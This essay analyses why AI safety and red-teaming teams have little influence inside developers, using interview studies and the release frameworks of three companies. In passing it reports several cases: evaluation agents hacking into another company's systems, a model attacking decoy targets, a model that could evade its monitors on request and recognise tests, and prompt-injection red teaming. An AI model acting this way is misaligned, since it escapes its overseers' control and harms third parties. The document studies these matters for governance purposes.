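# Why safety and red-teaming functions stay peripheral inside AI developers

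## What safety teams do inside an AI company, and what makes them peripheral

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ people to work out what harm a model could do and to reduce it. These people and the procedures they follow make up the company's safety function. Some shape how a model behaves, some test or attack it, and others build filters around it or write the rules it should follow. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

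Hardly anyone in the field disputes that companies should do this work, but people disagree about how much it changes. In a survey cited by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, 98% of leading experts on advanced AI agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside red teams. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with ethics workers in technology companies, reports that colleagues approved of the goals but that friction arose when anyone tried to carry them out.

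A safety function is peripheral when it has little effect on what the company builds, when it releases products or how it spends its resources, however large or well known the team is. The opposite is a mainstreamed function, which is so much a part of ordinary development decisions that work cannot proceed without it.

### The kinds of safety work

Alignment research tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations nobody planned for. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model could do if someone, or the model itself, put its abilities to the worst use. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, scored against a stated standard. People often confuse alignment research with dangerous-capability evaluation, but a model can become better aligned and more dangerous at the same time. OpenAI reports both changes in GPT-6 Astra,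 its flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reproduces the definition of the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

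Red teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures before others do. Red teamers keep changing their attacks until one succeeds, whereas an evaluator usually runs a fixed test and reports a score.

Product safeguards operate outside the model. They include classifiers that read requests and answers, limits on risky accounts, and monitors that halt a task. For example, on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with a different level of safeguards. The people who build these safeguards can therefore change what the public gets without changing the model.

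Policy and ethics teams are the hardest to define. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, reviewed 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven occupations, including engineers who build tools to monitor bias, analysts who interpret regulation, and directors who push a whole company to adopt its own principles. Much of this work is persuasion. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes ethics teams that use training and documentation to explain ideas such as fairness to product teams, who then decide what to do about them.

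### Where red teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the name to these simulations.

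Intelligence failures led governments to make the practice a formal function. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing assumptions. The US Department of Defense created formal red teams after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In computer security, the National Security Agency was already using independent evaluators in the 1980s to play the attacker against classified systems. Specialists in that field distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to find holes in a computer system. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a red team starts by modelling a particular adversary and looks for weaknesses from that adversary's point of view.

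*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to bring red teaming into AI. Few people in the field knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever, and in October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on red teaming as an assurance of safety.

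Military red teams attacked plans while commanders could still drop them. AI companies mostly attack a model that already exists, and Majumdar and colleagues think this misses the purpose. They want red teamers present at the very start of a project to ask whether the problem needs AI at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues instead that practitioners have forgotten that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, so they neglect the ordinary software around the model. Fixing this second problem requires giving red teamers access to that software, whereas Majumdar and colleagues' proposal requires including them in planning.

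*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the meaning of red-teaming as fuzzy and its organisation as still unformed. It also reports a concern that some red-teaming is "security theater", done more for show than for protection.

### One model from training to release

Astra is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI published its own fairly detailed account of the weeks before its release. The account describes the work more clearly than it describes who made the final decisions.

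Several safety functions contributed during training. OpenAI filtered the training data, in part to reduce personal information. It used a large set of worked examples to teach the model its Model Spec, a written statement of how OpenAI's models should behave, and it built rules for users under 18 into the later stages of training. Policy work therefore came in early, as text for the model to learn. Alignment researchers contributed "pre-training interventions" and more consistent grading in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. An automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red generated attacks for the model to train against. This partly weakens the 2025 complaint that AI red teams only test finished products, although GPT-Red doesn't test the decision to build a model.

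In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it hardened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level, which under its framework calls for safeguards even inside the company. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored every session in which the model used tools, and paused work that did not comply. It also introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, which a new Astra model had to pass before staff could use it.

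The capability evaluation combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the problems in training, so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

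Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a stricter refusal setting for high-risk accounts and a monitor that stops actions the user may not have authorised. The monitor kept running after launch. OpenAI also red-teamed the model by replaying old attacks and running new ones. An outside firm, Gray Swan, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), also reported that OpenAI had slowed the release for more safety testing and that a limited set of organisations got the model first.

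Without the emergency, safety work would begin and end in much the same way, with policy and alignment work during training and monitoring after release. Capability evaluation normally comes just before public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes evaluations before deployment, including those under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. OpenAI's gate before internal use was new, and it moved one kind of safety test from the end of the process towards the middle.

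### Five measures of being peripheral

Influence is hard to see directly. Nobody can rerun a launch without the safety team and compare. Five things are easier to observe.

- When the team enters. It passes if it starts while the decision its findings bear on is still open. A test that begins after the company has announced a launch date can still find something, but acting on the result has become expensive.
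- What information it sees. This covers the training data, other teams' test results, the planned safeguards and the launch plan itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a tester who meets only the commercial version may mistake its guardrails for the limits of the model.
- What staff and computing it commands. The team has to be able to direct them. Computing time that another department can take back on Friday does not count for much. OpenAI says that monitoring every tool-using session of its customers on Astra has a "significant compute cost", and a bill like that is better evidence of priority than a mission statement.
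- What decision rights it holds. A team may have the right to advise on a release, to require a condition for it, or to stop it. Advice alone fails.
- What the work does for a career. It passes if people who do it well advance about as fast as people who build the product. This affects who will be doing the work in two years, and how hard they will press an unwelcome finding today.

Weakness on one measure can undercut strength on another, so the measures cannot be added into a single score. The right to stop a release is of little use if the team learns about the release only once it is public. A team with full information may still have little influence when nobody has to answer its memos, although a well-informed adviser who arrives early can sometimes win by persuasion. A workable rule is to call a team peripheral when it lacks decision rights and is also brought in too late or poorly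 informed. Resources and careers act more slowly, and indicate whether a team's current influence is likely to last.

Whether a team is peripheral is a separate question from its size, independence or success. A team is independent if someone other than the head of the work under review pays, promotes and directs the reviewers. Such a team can hold a veto, or it can write reports that are ignored. A team with every right on the list may still approve a model that goes on to do damage, and a peripheral red team may find forty faults that nobody fixes.

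### Four cases

The first two cases below are invented, and the other two resemble arrangements that exist.

| Case | Entry | Information | Staff and computing | Decision rights | Career | Peripheral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous research group that never sees launch plans | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Two-person team that must sign before release | Depends on when it signs | Depends on what it can demand | Fails | Passes | Unknown | No |
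| Large contractor workforce that labels harmful output | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Outside evaluator with five days' access | Fails | Usually fails | Mixed | Fails | Passes | Yes |

Outsiders are most likely to overestimate the research group's influence, because it publishes, recruits well and has plenty of computing power. Its methods may even reach the product, as OpenAI says of the long-running alignment projects behind Astra. But another team decides whether to adopt a method and whether the result is good enough for a particular launch. If the research group finds a flaw, it cannot know whether a model with that flaw will ship next month.

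Two people cannot evaluate a frontier model by themselves, so they have to sign off based on evidence that others gathered. Refusing is hard if the form arrives the night before launch. Still, the release requires their signatures, which gives everyone preparing it a reason to bring them something they will accept. An observer can judge whether the signatures matter by asking how often the pair have withheld them or attached a condition. If they have signed every release on the last day and never asked for more tests, their veto is only a formality.

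The contractors are a hard case for this definition. Their labels can train the filters and shape the refusals, so they seem to have a large and early effect on what the company builds. Yet each of them applies someone else's rulebook, one output at a time, and has no standing to say that it misses the worst cases. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which field workers collected data but had little part in design or decisions. The headings in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar division, with crowd workers under model training and the release decision in its own section. The test is therefore how much effect a team's own judgement has, and by that test the labellers are peripheral even though their labelling is central.

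An outside evaluator can realistically expect five days to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers often get "black-box" access, meaning they can put questions to the model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. The company gives them limited information about the model, which they often cannot verify. In five days, they mostly run tests they had already prepared. A longer window, which in some assessments exceeds 20 working days, lets them design tests for that particular model and repeat the ones that went wrong.

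The same paper lists interference with release schedules among the drawbacks of longer access. That is a fair objection from the company's side, but it also implies that the schedule currently depends little on the evaluation's result. Careers are less of a problem for the evaluator's staff, because their own employer rewards the work and nobody at the developer can block their promotion. The evaluator's resources are mixed, since it has its own staff but relies on the developer for the model. It would stop being peripheral if the developer made a binding commitment to wait for the findings and act on them.

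### Decoupling

A company can have good reasons to employ a safety team but few to let it interfere. The standard account of how this happens comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because law, professional custom and public opinion expect them. These structures give an organisation legitimacy whether or not they improve its work. Their examples included safety departments, as well as No Smoking signs, which protect an organisation from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Because following such expectations strictly can make production less efficient, organisations let daily work diverge from the official structure and rely on trust instead of inspection.

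That gap is decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan expected where outputs are hard to judge, as in schools, and much less where customers can inspect what they buy. An AI developer combines both conditions. A programmer can tell within an hour whether a new model writes better code, but nobody can say with similar confidence how safe it is. On their argument, one would expect the company to manage capability work tightly and safety work more loosely.

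Policy and practice can diverge without bad faith. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, notes that this decoupling can also start lower in the organization, where people have unclear roles, few resources and incentives that conflict with the policy.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 is close to an example of practice diverging from policy. OpenAI lets the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release, but *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reported that AISI was unable to verify the safeguards in their final configuration. OpenAI said that it had addressed the issue and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. Testing did take place, so the gap is narrower than the article's title suggests. But the finished safeguards lacked a check by a body that OpenAI had not commissioned,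 which is the main thing that testing by a government institute is supposed to add.

The other form of decoupling is harder to spot, because everyone follows the policy. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes it as a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its procedures faithfully but they don't achieve their purpose. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) adds that this happens most in opaque fields, where observers struggle to connect a practice with its results or to measure the results at all. AI safety testing fits that description well.

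Astra is again an example. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI placed decoy targets around very difficult hacking problems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the score against signs that the model can recognise a test. OpenAI had also found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. The company had good reason to run the decoy test, but the link between passing it and being safe remains unproven, and a safety team could pass all five measures and still have this problem.

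Bromley and Powell expected organisations in such a state to grow more complicated, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their core goals. Ren and colleagues see the same danger for red teaming, which can become a formality that takes effort without uncovering risks. Wijen explains why stricter rules may help less than expected. Concrete, uniform requirements make compliance easy to check, but they work poorly for problems whose causes are tangled and vary from case to case. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score so high on them that the results are no longer informative. If a law had required those tests, OpenAI would have complied fully by running them but learned nothing from the results.

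## Status: who does the work and what it earns them

One explanation for the weak influence of safety work is the low status of the people who do it. Companies reward work they can sell or show. A safety team makes nothing to sell, and when it does its job well, its findings may delay another team's launch. Ambitious staff avoid such work if they can, so managers give it to people who can't easily refuse, such as interns, contractors and recent graduates. When those people find a problem, senior colleagues can ignore them with few consequences. Their findings then lead to no changes, which reinforces the work's low status.

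Researchers have documented who is assigned safety testing better than why the findings are not acted on. A junior tester's report may be ignored because of the tester's status, but it may also be ignored because it arrived in the last week of the project or because fixing the fault would mean rebuilding the product. In the latter two cases, the same report from a prominent expert would have been ignored too.

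### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or work close to it, recruiting them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through earlier participants' contacts. The first two interviews were pilots. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming firms, and two helped on government projects as interns or external experts. They tested AI for uses including online shopping, social media, schools and psychological therapy. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience.

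Two researchers independently labelled a first batch of transcripts with short descriptive codes. They settled their differences in discussion and ended up with 266 codes in 31 categories, sorted by whether an influence came from the individual, the organisation or the technology. This method is good at finding patterns in people's accounts of their work, but it can't establish how common a pattern is across an industry or what causes it.

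Ren and colleagues describe three patterns. In the first, which they call organisational resistance, the company refuses to make a change that a finding calls for. One tester's team, working on weather-prediction software, began by generating false disaster warnings with entertaining touches, and the leaders liked them enough to consider using them for social media promotion. The testers then got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The flaw was in the architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

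Organisational inertia means that the red team finds little because the organisation around it discourages a hard search. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults along the same lines and walk into the defenders' traps. Another recalled a manager who told testers to use their imaginations, assuming that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online, which is an assumption a red team ought to check.

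The researchers use "organisational mediocracy" to describe a company that accepts the findings but fixes only the worst of them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant firm in the industry. She reasoned that the least compliant firm would attract the regulator and the safest would spoil the customer's experience. By contrast, a team testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to step in when a test user showed signs of distress.

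Status mainly affects resistance. Inertia comes from working too closely with the people who built the model, so even a senior, admired red team could develop the same blind spots. Mediocracy depends on what the regulator punishes. Even the weather case is ambiguous, because the leaders had been happy with the same testers until the testers found something expensive.

### Who gets the work

The staffing examples give the status explanation more support. On one government project, six junior red teamers tested a system that seventeen senior engineers defended. On another, the red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues list a team size for 13 participants, ten of whom belonged to red teams of ten people or fewer. The exceptions include a team of 50 at a social media company, although the participant who worked there described a group of only four.

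Being outnumbered also creates social pressure. One participant said that the defenders, known as the blue team, usually had more people in a company's internal tests, and that his boss had implied the red team should not be too harsh. On the fifth day of one exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The tester on the weather project also believed that the leaders wanted the defenders to win. Both men worked for outside red-teaming firms, so the boss's hint may have reflected a wish to keep the client as much as any low opinion of the testers.

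The engineer at the e-commerce company described how women came to do her team's most distressing work. At first, mostly men reviewed the pornography that AI models generated. Some found that it affected their lives outside work, and those who were uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them all of this work. Her account suggests that the managers took the harm seriously enough to move the men, but responded by changing who did the job without changing the job itself.

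Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One participant said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and others relied on colleagues for informal care. A man who had labelled harmful content compared it to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. Counselling costs far less than computing time, so a tight budget probably does not explain its absence. More likely, the companies did not expect to keep these workers for long, or did not mind losing them.

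It is unclear how far these findings generalise. The sample is small and comes from one country, and most participants tested applications; few if any worked for a developer of frontier models. Both staffing examples come from projects with government links. The account of work passing from men to women comes from one participant, and only two of the 17 were women. Totals vary because some counts leave out the two pilots. The most important limitation is that the sample has no clear case of a senior, well-regarded red team for comparison. The study can therefore show that people with little authority often do this work, but not that their findings would have had more influence coming from more senior people.

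### Chores and credibility

Studies of AI ethics work in other countries fill part of this gap. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers and activists, mostly in North America and Europe. Widder often asked which part of their work excited them and which part felt like a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork needed to release a new system, including ethics questionnaires and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. One interviewee called the work "light", and another said it was something he had to do but did not need to do.

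A machine-learning engineer once figured out the release steps for a single product, and from then on her colleagues told her to do them every time, since she knew how. She had a master's degree and the same kind of job title as the others, and she was the only woman on the team. Her story fits the status explanation well, but it also shows how such a division of labour can arise without anybody deciding on it, because the team merely kept asking the person who had done the work last.

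Widder attributes the low standing of ethics work to engineers' view of knowledge, in which building systems is objective and ethics is a matter of opinion. Another of his interviewees encountered this view while developing virtual-reality software that showed every user a pair of white hands. As the only woman of colour on the team, she asked for a choice of skin colours and for a way to operate the software with one hand. She first cited papers on how diversity helps a product keep its users. When that failed, she described how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. She was told that nobody had asked for it, and the team made the hands grey.

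In this case the objection came early enough to act on, and a choice of skin colours is a much smaller change than a new architecture. The case is therefore better evidence than most that a speaker's standing affects how colleagues respond to her point. It is still one woman's account, and the team might have refused a senior man as well.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) looked at the same question inside groups. They had 16 people in three company teams and one activist group play a card game about what could go wrong with AI products, then interviewed 15 of them about how such discussions went in their normal work. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer seemed wrong, she would remember his 20 years at the company and wonder whether the mistake was hers. A man noticed that a young new colleague hardly spoke. Others said people tended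 to agree with senior professors. Another woman, whose colleagues had told her she was too negative, had begun to voice disagreement only on what she felt most strongly about.

This changes the status explanation slightly, because the person who made a finding may decide to keep quiet before senior colleagues can dismiss it. A company that counted only the warnings it had overruled would miss these cases. Hierarchy does not always silence people, though. One of the teams played the game with its own manager, and its members said they felt free to speak in front of her.

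Some people in the study also said that once an ethical problem became serious enough to threaten the product, it was treated as a product question instead. If that happens often, ethics staff get little credit for their best work, because the problems they are right about move to another department and they are left with those that colleagues consider minor. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* adds that the friction ethics workers met was especially harmful to those from marginalised backgrounds, who often have the least standing to begin with.

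In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) offer a competing account of why engineers leave this work to others. They interviewed 27 people who build AI, who readily acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought someone else should deal with them. Software engineers divide large systems into modules so that whoever works on one can ignore what happens inside the others. Widder and Nafus argue that this habit extends to responsibility. One engineer built demonstrations of machine translation for others to adapt. He knew that translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know it too, and he believed that the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system.

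That engineer thought the work belonged to a different part of the chain, but he did not look down on it. Widder and Nafus report that some responsible-AI tasks do fall to low-status staff. Both accounts can be true, but they call for different remedies. Better pay and more senior appointments might help where people look down on the work, but they would do little where everyone respects it and assumes someone else is doing it.

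### Well-paid researchers at frontier developers

The status explanation is hardest to apply to frontier developers, where some safety researchers are well paid, well known and widely read in the field. If low status were the main reason safety staff lack influence, those at these companies should have considerable say over releases.

However, pay and fame are poor indicators of authority. A high salary may reflect how few people can do the job, or how much a rival would offer. Fame comes from readers outside the company and doesn't necessarily bring any power over decisions, as with the research group that never sees launch plans.

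Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru shows that a researcher can have prestige but little authority. Gebru co-authored the paper that introduced model cards, an idea Google promoted in a prominent blog post. In 2020 she tried to publish another paper, about the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Widder writes that Google fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. He could find no similar blog post about the second paper. The standing that Google had been glad to use when her research gave it a tool did not protect her when she questioned what the company was building. The dispute was over a publication, so we can't tell from it how much say she would have had over a release, but a researcher who can't be sure of publishing a warning is unlikely to be able to stop a launch.

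Some kinds of safety work at a frontier developer also carry more status than others. Widder cites earlier research finding that AI practitioners valued work on models above work on the data behind them. Unlike filling in release documents, rerunning last month's tests or reviewing harmful output, alignment research resembles the work that engineers admire, since it involves experiments on models and leads to papers. If the same order holds at frontier developers, the most admired safety staff may be those least involved in the launch, while people with less standing do the tasks closest to it. This is conjecture, but it would explain how a company could honour its safety researchers and still rush its safety checks.

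The evidence on hiring loosely fits this picture. Rismani and Moon found that responsible-AI jobs advertised between 2020 and 2022 often called for skill in handling people. Managers needed business acumen and directors needed to build relationships. They also cite an earlier description of the AI ethicist's role that named bravery as the most important trait. Employers have less need to look for bravery when a post carries real authority. More recently, developers seem to have shifted towards hiring engineers to build evaluation software, attack models and compare the results with the thresholds in a safety framework. This work produces code and numbers, so Widder's findings suggest that other engineers would respect it more than they respect discussion.

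Job advertisements are weak evidence of influence. They show vacancies rather than staff, and a safety team that doubles in size still becomes a smaller share of the company if the rest of the staff triples. Data that would test the status explanation directly, such as how quickly evaluators are promoted compared with the engineers whose models they test, are hard to find.

The computing power a safety team gets may indicate its status better than salaries do. The e-commerce engineer in Ren and colleagues' study thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu had the resources to take security seriously, while companies trying to catch up used their scarce chips to attract users. She was describing competitors from the outside, so her view is only modest evidence. If she is right, safety teams at the leading developers have more resources than most of the red teamers in the study,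 but they could still lack any say over what happens to their results.

Influence does not always depend on personal standing. The rule behind OpenAI's blocking evaluation of Astra applied regardless of the tester's seniority. Status probably matters most where no such rule exists and the outcome depends on persuasion.

### How control staff have gained influence elsewhere

In other organisations, some people who check their colleagues' work have become influential without being promoted. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Ruthanne Huising (2015) compared two groups of specialists who oversaw safety rules in university laboratories. Both had formal authority, but that doesn't guarantee that scientists will follow the rules. One group kept doing menial jobs in the laboratories, which Huising calls scut work. Its members learned how each laboratory ran and gave the scientists a reason to welcome their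 visits, and the scientists became more willing to comply. The other group had handed the menial jobs to someone else and found its authority harder to exercise.

According to the status explanation, chores keep safety staff's standing low. Huising's study suggests that chores can also help staff gain influence. The engineer who ended up with all her team's release paperwork did not benefit in this way, probably because she had no formal authority for the chores to reinforce and because she could fill in a model card alone at her desk, whereas Huising's specialists had to go into the laboratories and deal with the people they were checking. An AI evaluator might get closer to the specialists' position by helping a product team set up its tests or track down a fault, provided that the evaluator also has some right to insist on a repair.

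Another way to gain influence is to make something that decision-makers want to use. *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years as they competed with other experts for decision-makers' attention. Personal connections helped, but the study gives a central place to what it calls toolmaking, which meant adopting and then reworking tools for analysing and reporting risk. When managers use an expert's tool to discuss a decision, the expert can influence it without attending every meeting.

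Something similar happened to the red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues whose boss had told him to let the defenders win. He needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but there was little on the web. He found that ChatGPT could rewrite a single false story in many versions without making it less convincing. His whole team adopted the method, and eventually the red team began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team. He does not say whether more faults were fixed as a result. Still, the red team took the lead from a larger team without new staff or a change in its formal powers.

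Automated tools are not yet common in red teaming. Of the 15 participants in the main study, 11 had high hopes for them but held back from using those available, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs.

Toolmaking also affects which problems people take seriously. An engineer in Widder's study disliked model cards because two people could fill in the same card differently, so his team built software to calculate the answers. Widder accepts that quantification has given ethics work some legitimacy, but he argues that it disadvantages people who speak from experience. The developer who objected to the white hands had no measurement to support her complaint, and an automated model card would have missed it unless someone had already thought to measure the problem.

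Testers' influence also depends on who designs their tools. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive words compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. At the social media company, each member of a four-person team watched for a different set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within their assigned keywords. Managers used these lists, but the testers had not written them, so the lists gave the testers no influence and limited in advance what they could find.

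## Position: reporting lines, timing and the right to stop a release

Whether a safety tester can hold up a launch depends on her team's position in the company, which has three parts. The first is the reporting line, which determines whom the team answers to, and so who sets its budget and reviews its staff. The second is timing, meaning when the team starts work. Even a celebrated tester can fail to delay a launch if she first sees the model four days before it ships. The third is the decision right, which may be to advise on a release, set conditions for it or stop it. Even a junior tester can hold up a launch if the rules give her that right.

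A company can change a red team's reporting line, its timing or its power to stop a release without changing the other two. Suppose a red team reports to the head of product, gets each model in the last week before launch and writes a memo that nobody has to act on. If the company moves the team under its general counsel, nobody in product can punish it for an awkward memo, but the memo still arrives in the last week and nobody has to act on it. If the team stays under product but receives a new version of the model every Friday during training, it finds faults sooner, but the head of product can still ignore them. If the company instead requires the team's signature for a release, the team can block a launch, but it still sees the model only in the last week and would have to defy the head of product, who decides its bonuses.

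The rights to advise on a release, set conditions for it and stop it overlap. A condition that takes a month to meet works much like a stop. If the chief executive can overrule a stop the same afternoon, it is closer to advice, although the chief executive has to make that decision personally.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI moved safety work earlier and let it set conditions on training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was building in alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads until their training runs met the tougher requirements. Neither change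 required separating safety from research in the reporting line, and Glaese's title covers both.

### Who decides at three developers

Safety frameworks are the best public evidence of who has the right to make which decisions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists accountability, the timing of evaluations and conditions for halting development among the elements they share. The chain of decision-makers for each element differs a good deal between companies.

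OpenAI's main document is still its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, but no replacement had appeared among OpenAI's *Safety* posts by 9 November. Under the existing framework, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can recommend approving a deployment, or it can ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so even these requests are advisory.

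In 2024 OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. But company leaders brief the committee on the evaluations, so it relies on information from the people whose decision it is reviewing.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, the company undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it. This stop depends on someone deciding what is acceptable, and OpenAI refers readers to the older framework for the details of who decides. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and several executives may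 propose changes to the new document, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval.

Anthropic gives a safety official a share in the release decision. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. Jared Kaplan was already chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, so the person sharing this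 decision has not been separate from the research leadership.

The policy also lets staff bypass the reporting line by reporting breaches anonymously. At least one of the executives who receive these reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board.

After the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report, they send it, along with the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Directors can therefore read objections that an executive might leave out of a briefing, but they normally read them after the decision.

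The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This argument holds that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems pose much of it anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision "partly based" on such an assessment. Under the policy's wording, two executives keep the decision if the argument plays only a minor role, and the policy does not specify who judges this.

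Anthropic's timing rules are looser than its decision rights. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic may therefore be using a riskier model before outsiders see any analysis of it. It then assesses in the next Risk Report whether that use was reasonable.

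Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind tests models against warning thresholds set below its "critical capability levels". If a model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. An earlier version of the framework named several councils that might fill this role. The company's chief operating officer has co-chaired one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council. A council whose approval is required has a stronger right to stop a release than OpenAI's advisers have, but it is hardly independent of management.

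| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Internal safety teams, with outside experts if invited | Internal experts, with outside parties as appropriate | Internal teams, with outside experts as needed |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |
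| Who can overrule | Board committee can delay a release | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | No outside body named |
| What the board sees | Leadership's briefings on major releases | Risk Report, decision and internal feedback | No board role set out |

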